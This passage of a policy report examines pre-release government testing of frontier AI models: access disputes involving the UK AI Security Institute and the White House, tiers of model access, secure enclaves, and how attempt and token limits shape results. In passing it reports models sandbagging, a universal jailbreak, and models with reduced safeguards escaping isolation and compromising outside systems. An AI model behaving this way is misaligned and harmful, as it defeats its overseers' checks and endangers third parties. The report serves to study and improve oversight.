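On the same assumptions, a 14-day window would close on the last day of testing, before anyone had analysed the results. A 90-day window would leave time for five rounds of analysis, fixes and retesting, or for much longer tests. But developers reasonably objected to 90 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after Mythos 5.1, so a full 90-day review of the older model would still have been under way when its successor was ready.

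AISI's work on the Zero Energy range gives some idea of whether ten days of testing is realistic. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI could fit 12 runs into four days only by running some of them at the same time. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so 12 runs, one after another, would take about three weeks. How much testing fits into a window therefore depends partly on how many copies of the model the developer lets testers run at once.

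Those four days also don't include preparation. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, so testers who discover an unexpected ability during a 30-day window will rarely have time to build a serious new test for it, and may not have time to repeat a faulty one. A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, and AISI plans to separate the two starting points in the next version of the range. AISI published its findings on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended. Four days of analysis may be enough for a private warning to the developer, but probably not for a report that outsiders can check.

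### Earlier complaints about late access

Britain had trouble getting models in time long before the American order. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on safety testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to separate procedures in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

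The Bletchley promise had no timetable, so it is hard to say when a company had broken it. Clark's objection also had some merit, since the institute was only months old and neither side had much practice with handovers of unreleased models. Clegg's objection has stayed relevant longer. If every government with a testing body asks for its own month before release, developers will either test with several at once or choose an order, and an American company has obvious reasons to put Washington first.

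The next dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to users in March 2025 without a safety report, publishing a short one about three weeks later. In August 2025 Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

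Google had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March version "experimental". But people outside the company were already using the model, so any harm it could do was already possible. A contract should therefore define what counts as release. Otherwise, a developer can put a model into use under a label of its choice and still describe a later test as pre-deployment.

### The autumn dispute over British access

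In the 2024 and 2025 disputes, critics blamed the companies. In autumn 2026 it became harder to tell who had made the decision.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without AISI testing and limited access to a set of American organisations. The company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including some abroad, as quickly as possible. ITPro reported that British officials had told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out.

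OpenAI was still cooperating at about the same time. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before. OpenAI unveiled that model on 3 September, according to the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi. Two American developers with comparable models were treating the same British institute differently within days of each other, so the Mythos 5.1 decision at first looked like Anthropic's own.

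Politico gave another explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these launches and counts Anthropic's as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Neither company would comment.

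Stan cites two reasons that a senior US official gave Politico. The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason for delaying AISI's access is plausible for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations could use. Every extra holder adds some risk of a leak, and a few weeks' head start lets American defenders find and patch flaws. But the delay leaves British defenders with less warning. The argument is weaker for a model about to go on general sale, because keeping it from AISI protects American systems only until the launch, when attackers can buy access.

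The claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. The policy could still have been consistent if US agencies had finished with that model before AISI began. Otherwise, the White House either applied the policy unevenly or adopted it only in September. Politico did not establish whether the request came before the launch of Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic may have made that decision on its own.

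The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed course. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue and said the two governments had worked closely on it. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

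His caution was justified, because the reversal removed an objection without giving AISI any right to a model. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that access to OpenAI's models did resume. There is less evidence that access to Anthropic's models did. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a report on Mythos 5.2 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The report shows that at least one outside group examined the model, but not that AISI did. AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other developers' models.

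### The home government as a third party

A contract between AISI and Anthropic might not have prevented the September dispute, because the pressure came from a government that would not have been a party to it. The White House had already been involved for some months in decisions about access. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, and that it had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

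The official's denial and the sources' account can both be true, because a government that doesn't approve releases can still tell a company who it would prefer to get access first. Such requests carry weight partly because Washington has stronger tools. In June, for example, temporary export restrictions cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. A company that has been through that may treat the next request as almost an order.

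The American framework could make this sequence routine. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count among the trusted partners that receive a model after the US review. If AISI qualified, it could still receive each model up to a month after the Americans, perhaps with only days left before launch. If not, its access would depend on a separate understanding between London and Washington, like the one reached in October.

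The EU AI Office's legal powers would not remove this problem. If the US government asked a US developer to hold back a model that the Office had demanded for evaluation, the developer would risk a European fine by waiting, or angering its own government by handing the model over. It might instead delay its European launch, which would also delay any test that depends on the model being on the European market.

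## How deep the access goes and what developers may protect

Two testers can reach different conclusions about the same version of a model if one has black-box access, which only allows sending it questions, and the other can retrain it or examine its internals. Grey-box access adds some internals or extra controls, and white-box access exposes the internal workings, sometimes including the weights. Deeper access lets a tester rule out more explanations for a low score, but the developer also risks more.

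### From a customer account to the weights

An ordinary account on the programming interface (API) shows what a customer can get from the product today, but the product's filters can hide what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that usage limits may stop testers from collecting enough answers for a sound result. The developer risks no more than it does with any customer, but that still includes the risk of distillation, which means querying a model on a large scale to build another. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

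Higher rate limits help testers detect dangerous tasks that a model completes only rarely. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, a tester limited to 20 attempts has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. With 300 attempts, which a patient attacker would make, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The extra volume also gives a dishonest tester more material for distillation, but the developer knows who is sending the questions and how many.

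A reduced-safeguard version may be the model with its surrounding filters switched off, or a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. A model with its filters off may still refuse because of its training. Testers who have neither version may mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. However, anyone who got into the account of a tester with a reduced-safeguard version would have a model that helps with attacks.

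Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw text can help a tester tell whether the model failed, refused or deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. It is imperfect evidence because a model may not write down everything that led to its answer. It is also good material for training a competitor's model, and Hurel and colleagues list it among the data that could support this practice, known as distillation.

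Some testers can also see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each candidate for its next token. An ordinary user sees only the token the model picks. With these numbers, a tester can read off a one-in-a-thousand chance that would otherwise take thousands of samples to estimate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this could partly make up for a short testing window. But outsiders can use the same numbers to work out a model's size and some of its architecture.

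Fine-tuning means training the model further on the tester's own examples. It shows how much a determined user could get out of the model with some extra work, and it can bring out behaviour that no prompt had triggered. It matters most if customers can also fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal the weights. Examples that remove a safeguard would help an attacker if they leaked. If the developer runs the training on its own servers, the tester can't keep the examples secret from it.

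Activations are the numbers a network computes as text passes through it, and gradients show how a small change to any number would alter the output. Testers can train a simple detector on the activations to look for sandbagging, or change the activations directly to provoke a hidden behaviour. On open models, white-box methods like these have uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer tests had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026, so the case for using them there rests on analogy with open models. The risk is that a skilled thief could use activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of the model.

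A tester who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it and inspect its activations without the developer's permission or oversight, and can repeat the tests years later. But the developer has no sure way to check that the tester has deleted its copy. Most of the technical benefit doesn't require possession, because the developer can run the fine-tuning and return the activations while keeping the weights on its own servers. Possession mainly allows the tester to work independently of the developer and in secret.

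Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case two years earlier, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions bias which ones they try. They may also misjudge why an input produced an output, because they know too little about the model's design. Casper's group therefore wanted auditors to have white-box access and information about how the company built the model. Casper is also an author of the 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

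The argument for deeper access applies mostly to reassuring results. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs, the result was convincing without access to the model's activations. If it had failed all 12, readers would have wanted to know whether AISI had tried fine-tuning, read the reasoning text and looked for sandbagging. A developer that grants only shallow access therefore makes it hard for testers to clear even a harmless model.

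### Three access levels

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which also cover information and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
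| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning text, filters on or off | Standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in capability |
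| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct testing of the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports with transcripts | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the result, or cases where privacy tools make deep access safe |

Even AL1 gives testers far more access than a customer gets. The paper bases this level partly on an inference from the Code's rules for monitoring after release, which require access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their reasoning text. It argues that the same access before release would carry similar risks and costs, so developers should grant it then too.

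The paper calls AL2 the "state of the art" because developers have already granted most of its parts at one time or another. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. The paper considers AL2 "clearly within reach" today. AL3 goes beyond any access the paper found in public records, though it acknowledges that companies may be granting more than they disclose.

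The scheme gives developers more influence than may be apparent. The Code defines "best practice" as what model providers accept among themselves, so if several of them cut back access, the minimum could fall too. The proposed uses also depend on someone deciding in advance whether an update is minor. Before an outside test, usually only the developer has the results needed to judge that. If that judgement is mistaken or self-serving, the test would be shallow and may not correct the error.

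Actual tests also fall short on time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 took four days. Twenty working days would fill almost all of the 30-day American window, leaving little time for fixes.

The labels AL1 to AL3 could cause trouble in contracts because papers define them differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels but place raw reasoning text and standing instructions in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. Hurel and colleagues also include the weights in AL3, while the AL3 of Charnock and colleagues can work through an interface to the developer's servers. An agreement that provides for "AL1 access" should list what that includes.

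### What the RUSI workshops found

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and AI developers' staff. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models but excludes access by government regulators, so it applies to AISI and CAISI only by analogy. A government may vet its staff more strictly than a small evaluator can, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies.

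The paper sorts the dangers into seven categories:

- model theft, either by copying the weights or by distillation
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about the training to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour
- safety bypass, including jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, when an attacker steals a tester's login
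- access persistence, when access stays open after the agreed end and someone exploits it

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the harm that may follow. The authors' Access–Risk Matrix then sets these dangers against kinds of access. A "high" rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
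|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The full matrix assigns some risk to every kind of access and treats changing the internals as the most dangerous, because an attacker could tamper with the model's behaviour directly. But that row combines two different cases. If a tester fine-tunes a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, no customer uses the altered model. The danger of manipulation is much greater if the tester can modify the version that customers use, which a test hardly ever requires.

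The authors conclude that unrevoked access amplifies the other dangers at every level, and that developers should manage logins and revocation carefully whatever the type of test. They suggest logins that expire automatically, end dates in contracts and regular searches for dormant accounts. As an example, they cite an Anthropic contractor that left an online folder open to anyone. The folder held guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning, and there was no evidence of malicious use. The case shows how easily people forget to close off access, but it did not involve an evaluator's account.

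Most of the paper's other examples also come from outside model testing. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Those researchers received files they could copy, which is the riskiest way to give access. None of the examples involves a government tester, but this is only weak evidence that government testing is safe, because companies disclose few incidents. The paper calls its ratings "merely indicative".

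The paper argues against blanket restrictions on access, even though Google supported the work and AI developers took part. But it makes the developer responsible for every technical control it proposes, so the company that secures the test also decides what testers can reach. As one safeguard against capability reconstruction, the paper proposes that the developer review the pattern of a tester's queries. This might detect theft, but it would also show the developer what honest testers are asking.

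### Which fears justify which limits

A developer can limit how testers handle what they receive, for example by requiring locked rooms or background checks. These limits usually leave the finding intact. A developer can also limit which methods testers use or what they may publish, but this needs a stronger reason because it can change the finding.

Developers' best-founded fear is that someone will steal the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, in *Position* (2025), put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars and note that a company may have reason to keep the weights even from some of its own employees. The risk of theft justifies refusing to let evaluators download the weights, or allowing a download only into a very secure facility. It is a much weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning or access to activations through the developer's own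 servers, because the weights remain there. The developer can reduce the remaining risk of reconstruction by capping the number of queries.

Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as creating a high risk that someone could reconstruct a model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Testers who measure hacking ability rarely need the whole training recipe. They may need to know what proportion of the training data was hacking material, which a company can disclose without handing over the data. A nondisclosure agreement can cover the rest. Trade secrecy is a poor argument for suppressing a test score, because the score reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model.

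A leaked attack method can do harm quickly. The universal jailbreak that AISI's experts found in GPT-5.5 would have been useful to criminals until OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. Security researchers commonly tell the company first and publish after a fix. A developer can fairly ask for that delay and for encrypted storage in the meantime. It has no comparable reason to stop testers from looking for jailbreaks or from saying how many hours it took to find one.

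Test results may contain dangerous information. A full transcript of a biology test, for example, might describe how to work with a particular pathogen. Charnock and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the result and restricting the riskiest material to evaluators with strong security. Governments share this concern, and they may have written the most sensitive questions themselves. The danger is therefore a reason for both sides to agree on what to remove, rather than for the developer to decide alone.

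A tester's employee might misuse access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Developers face the same problem with their own staff, and American prosecutors have charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Vetting, small teams and logs are sensible for both testers and developers. These measures slow a test down but don't restrict what testers can investigate.

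A model with reduced safeguards can also cause trouble without any disloyal employee. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in its own hacking tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Keeping outsiders away would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the tests itself. AISI has changed the security of its test environment since its own agents acted against real targets in July, and on 1 October 2026 it published an update on the changes and the remaining work.

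Companies may worry that a records request or a lawsuit will force a government to reveal what they shared with it. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Classified records have their own exemption. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects information a public body received in confidence, and it has a separate exemption for commercial interests, which officials must weigh against the public interest. In a lawsuit, judges can restrict who sees trade secrets.

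These protections leave some risk of disclosure, because a contract cannot exempt an agency from a statute. But a records request covers only records the agency holds, so a company could let testers read technical documents on its own systems without letting them keep copies. If the agency keeps little beyond its own tasks and scores, fear of disclosure is a weak reason to refuse the test.

Access also takes staff time, which may matter more to a company in the weeks before a launch than any of these dangers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions frequent technical meetings with its government partners and daily contact at critical phases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a single liaison and standard terms would reduce the burden.

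### When the tester also wants the tool

In August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba did not say which he meant or whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

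The NSA intends to use advanced models in its operations. A national security directive from June required intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

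The agency whose director decides which models qualify for early review is therefore also a customer for those models' capabilities. One reason to combine the roles is that people who break into networks for a living are well placed to judge a model's hacking ability. But an agency that finds a model useful has less reason to want the developer to weaken it. It might also prefer to keep quiet about software flaws the model finds so it can exploit them. For comparison, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for AISI's security work with companies: to help governments understand the risks and to help developers protect their systems.

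Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on certain military uses of its models. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA obtained its own exceptions. A developer in such a dispute may hesitate to hand over a reduced-safeguard version for testing if it suspects the agency will also use it for other purposes. This worry is based on the agency's incentives, since none of these events shows that the NSA has used a test copy in an operation.

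Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for limits on use and for insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements when a developer gives the government a covered model. A contract could therefore ban operational use of a test copy, though the ban would be harder to enforce than to write. If the developer hosted the model, it could detect a breach from its logs, but the NSA would be very unlikely to send secret targets through a company's servers. If the agency ran its own copy, the agency, not the developer, would hold the logs.

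The NSA has a practical reason to want its own copy, since parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic, according to Defense One. A separate testing team, with its own accounts and logs open to a security-cleared auditor, would address the developer's fear more directly than withholding the model.

### Ways to test without handing over the secrets

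Testing on the developer's premises protects the weights well. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use review rooms, escorts and staff screening for outside inspections. But the testers would be using machines the developer had prepared, and a government would be reluctant to bring classified tasks into the building. An interface that runs fine-tuning jobs or returns activations from the developer's servers offers similar protection without the travel, but the developer can still see the questions.

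If the model is tested on isolated government computers, the tester can keep its tasks secret, but the developer has to send out a copy of the model and trust the government to guard it. The American framework may work this way, though Axios' sources did not say who would run the high-security environments and keep the access logs.

Nolan takes the framework's limit on employees' access to apply to the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company that joins could have to restrict its own use of a new model for up to 30 days. That would be a large concession, because developers use unreleased models in their own work. The limit could instead apply to government employees, which would make it an ordinary precaution against insiders.

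Logs help investigators trace a leak, but a log that includes the text of every question reveals the test to anyone who reads it. A contract could divide the log so that the developer keeps the account names, times and volumes, the tester keeps the text, and an auditor trusted by both compares the two parts if something goes wrong.

Charnock and colleagues argue that other testers can replicate a result only if they have stable access to the same version of the model, and automatic expiry would end that access. Access could therefore end by default on an agreed date but reopen for a retest.

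### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while the processor works on it, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. Before sending anything in, the developer and the tester can each ask for an attestation, a signed statement of exactly what software the enclave is running. In principle, the developer can supply a model and the tester can supply questions without either seeing the other's material.

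AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024. They used stand-ins for the real secrets: GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side provides a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents.
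2. A researcher uses the mock versions to write the test program and submits it with rules on what goes in and what comes out.
3. Both organisations review and sign the program, and they check the enclave's attestation.
4. The real model and questions travel to the enclave through an encrypted channel.
5. The program runs, the results go to the authorised researcher, and the enclave shuts down and erases what is left.

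The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The sealed hardware reduces speed by less than 5 per cent, so agreeing on the test was the bigger obstacle in this small trial.

In August 2026 OpenMined announced a later trial with real secrets, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a private body, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves, using unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software used in the trial, so it has an interest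 in the result, but the trial shows that a large developer will let outsiders test a proprietary model with questions it cannot see.

The Flash-Lite trial was an easier case than testing a leading model before release, because Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025 that customers could already use. Both trials also put prepared questions to a model, whereas an agent in a hacking test may work for hours with many tools, and every connection out of the enclave is a possible leak. Trask and colleagues warn that large models need clusters of processors, and that the timing of messages between the processors could reveal secrets. In their trial, the researcher could also see the model's architecture.

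Enclaves also don't remove the developer's control. In the 2024 procedure, Anthropic had to approve the test program even though it could not see the questions. A developer in that position can refuse a method it dislikes, and may learn a lot about the test from the program's code. The developer does need some say over the program, because a malicious one could copy the model's weights into the results. As a compromise, the two sides could agree on a list of acceptable reasons for refusal, such as the program returning too much data.

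The testers have to trust the chip maker and whoever runs the attestation service, which in 2024 meant Nvidia and Microsoft. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on research into evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and intends the results to inform voluntary standards. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project that applied the idea outside AI models, letting researchers study data from the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing it.

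### What chemical weapons inspectors do about secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict through a rule called managed access. When inspectors visit a site because another country has accused the host government of a breach, the host government may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances. It can also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

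A government that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. If it keeps a building closed, for example, it might open a neighbouring one or let inspectors take a sample at the door. No country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a serious dispute.

An AI testing agreement could likewise require a developer that refuses one kind of access to offer an alternative. A developer that refuses to release activations could run the tester's sandbagging detector while the tester watches. One that refuses fine-tuning access could train a copy of the model on the tester's examples and let the tester query it. A written assurance would be a weaker substitute. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict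 the company's internal results. METR could not verify this from the statement alone.

The convention requires the inspected government to offer the alternative. The published British memoranda and NIST's summaries of the American agreements contain no such requirement, so a developer can refuse a method under those terms without offering another.

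## Who chooses the tasks, the effort and the test environment

Government testers write their own questions even when the developer controls nearly everything about their access to the model. The developer often decides how many times they can ask each question and how long the model can work on it. A model that fails under tight limits may still succeed for a user who gives it more attempts or more time.

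### From a worry to a task

Testers first choose a subject area. In its 2024 account, the AI Security Institute listed four: misuse of chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on society, such as manipulation; AI systems that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. It looked for risks with the greatest potential for harm, and for areas where a government has special expertise or where nobody else was doing the work. It needed no developer's permission to choose them. The American order uses a classified benchmark that measures only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify for early review.

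The testers then work out how a model could contribute to harm and build tasks that test the steps involved. If they are worried about beginners, they write prompts the way a beginner would, or take them from real conversations. They also need to cover the whole subject. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how the model would do in the others.

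The time available affects which kinds of test they can use. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They run within a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work on getting the best out of the model and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests use teams of experts, and sometimes studies that compare people working with and without AI. They can take several weeks.

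A worrying result in one tier of tests triggers the next, heavier tier. AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often a light test would miss something a heavier one would catch. If a developer allows a week for testing, the testers may have to stop after the first tier, even if the result would trigger the second.

In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems, especially as risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model. A test shortly before release comes too late for those risks. AISI can write a task about how a model behaves inside the company building it, but it needs the company's consent to run the task there, so better tasks alone are not enough. AISI wants to work out best practice with developers rather than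 impose requirements, and that work could later inform formal standards.

### What testers settle themselves

| Choice | What testers can decide alone | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject areas and tasks | Both, including secret tasks | Whether filters block the model's answers |
| Tools | Any software on the testers' own machines | Tools built into the developer's product, and advice on using them |
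| Number of attempts | The number they plan | Rate limits, how many copies run at once, and the length of the testing window |
| Computing budget per attempt | Their own cap | Any lower cap in the service or the contract |
| Grading | What counts as success or as cheating | Access to the model's raw reasoning, which can help expose cheating |
| Stopping rule | When to stop within the window | When access ends |
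| Environment | Networks, internet access and monitoring on their own systems | Conditions attached to a reduced-safeguard version |

Developers also influence tests through advice. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model in several forms, along with a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent. A guide like this can prevent low scores caused only by poor set-up. But if every tester follows the same guide, they all run the model the way the developer thinks works best, and an attacker may find a better way.

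### What a limit on attempts does to the result

Suppose a model solves a task in 5 per cent of single attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so it solves the task at least once in about 40 per cent of ten-attempt trials. With fifty attempts, that rises to about 92 per cent. The number of attempts allowed can therefore determine whether a tester truthfully reports that the model usually fails the task or nearly always solves it.

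The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a misleading prompt leads every attempt to the same mistake, the fiftieth adds almost nothing. An average over many tasks can also mislead. A model that scores 5 per cent on 100 tasks might solve five of them every time and the other 95 never, in which case repeated attempts would not raise its score. Testers can check for this by publishing results for each task.

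A model that fails in all 20 runs could still have a true success rate as high as about 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 14 per cent the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit. The last column of the table shows what the limit would mean for an attacker who can try 100 times.

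| Runs, all of them failures | Highest true success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Whoever caps the number of runs limits what the test can rule out. If a developer allows only 20 runs, even the best testers cannot show that the success rate is below 1 per cent. The cap weakens a bad result much less, because one clear success proves that the model can do the task.

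For long tasks, time is a bigger obstacle than money. AISI estimated a cost of roughly $85 a run for two closed models on its simulated company network, so 300 runs would cost about $25,500. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, and 300 runs of that length would take 4,620 hours. To finish in ten days, testers would need about 20 copies of the model running around the clock. A developer preparing for a launch may have other uses for that capacity, so testers would do well to have the contract specify how many copies they can run at once.

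### How much computing each attempt gets

Testers also limit how long an agent can work on each attempt, usually by capping its tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, examines how much this cap affects results. The researchers raised the cap step by step and recorded how many tasks each model solved at each level, how reliably and efficiently it solved them, and how hard the hardest solved task was. They used AISI's own hacking tasks and public benchmarks in software, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare.

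Models solved about 8 per cent of the hacking tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million. On the public software benchmarks, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent, but on the healthcare benchmark every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

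The cap had an even larger effect on the time horizon, a common measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among the past year's leading models was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. At that ratio, a horizon that seemed to double every eight months would really be doubling every five. A government that tested with small budgets would underestimate both the danger and how quickly it is growing.

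A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that a government worries about most. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Agents used thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, and millions on work that would take an hour.

The horizons are estimates from a statistical fit. The link between human time and tokens varies widely from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test set. However, the main result held under two ways of limiting effort. In work published in March 2026, AISI capped tokens, while Irregular, a private security-testing company, capped the number of turns an agent could take. Both found that larger budgets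 raised success rates, with bigger gains for newer models.

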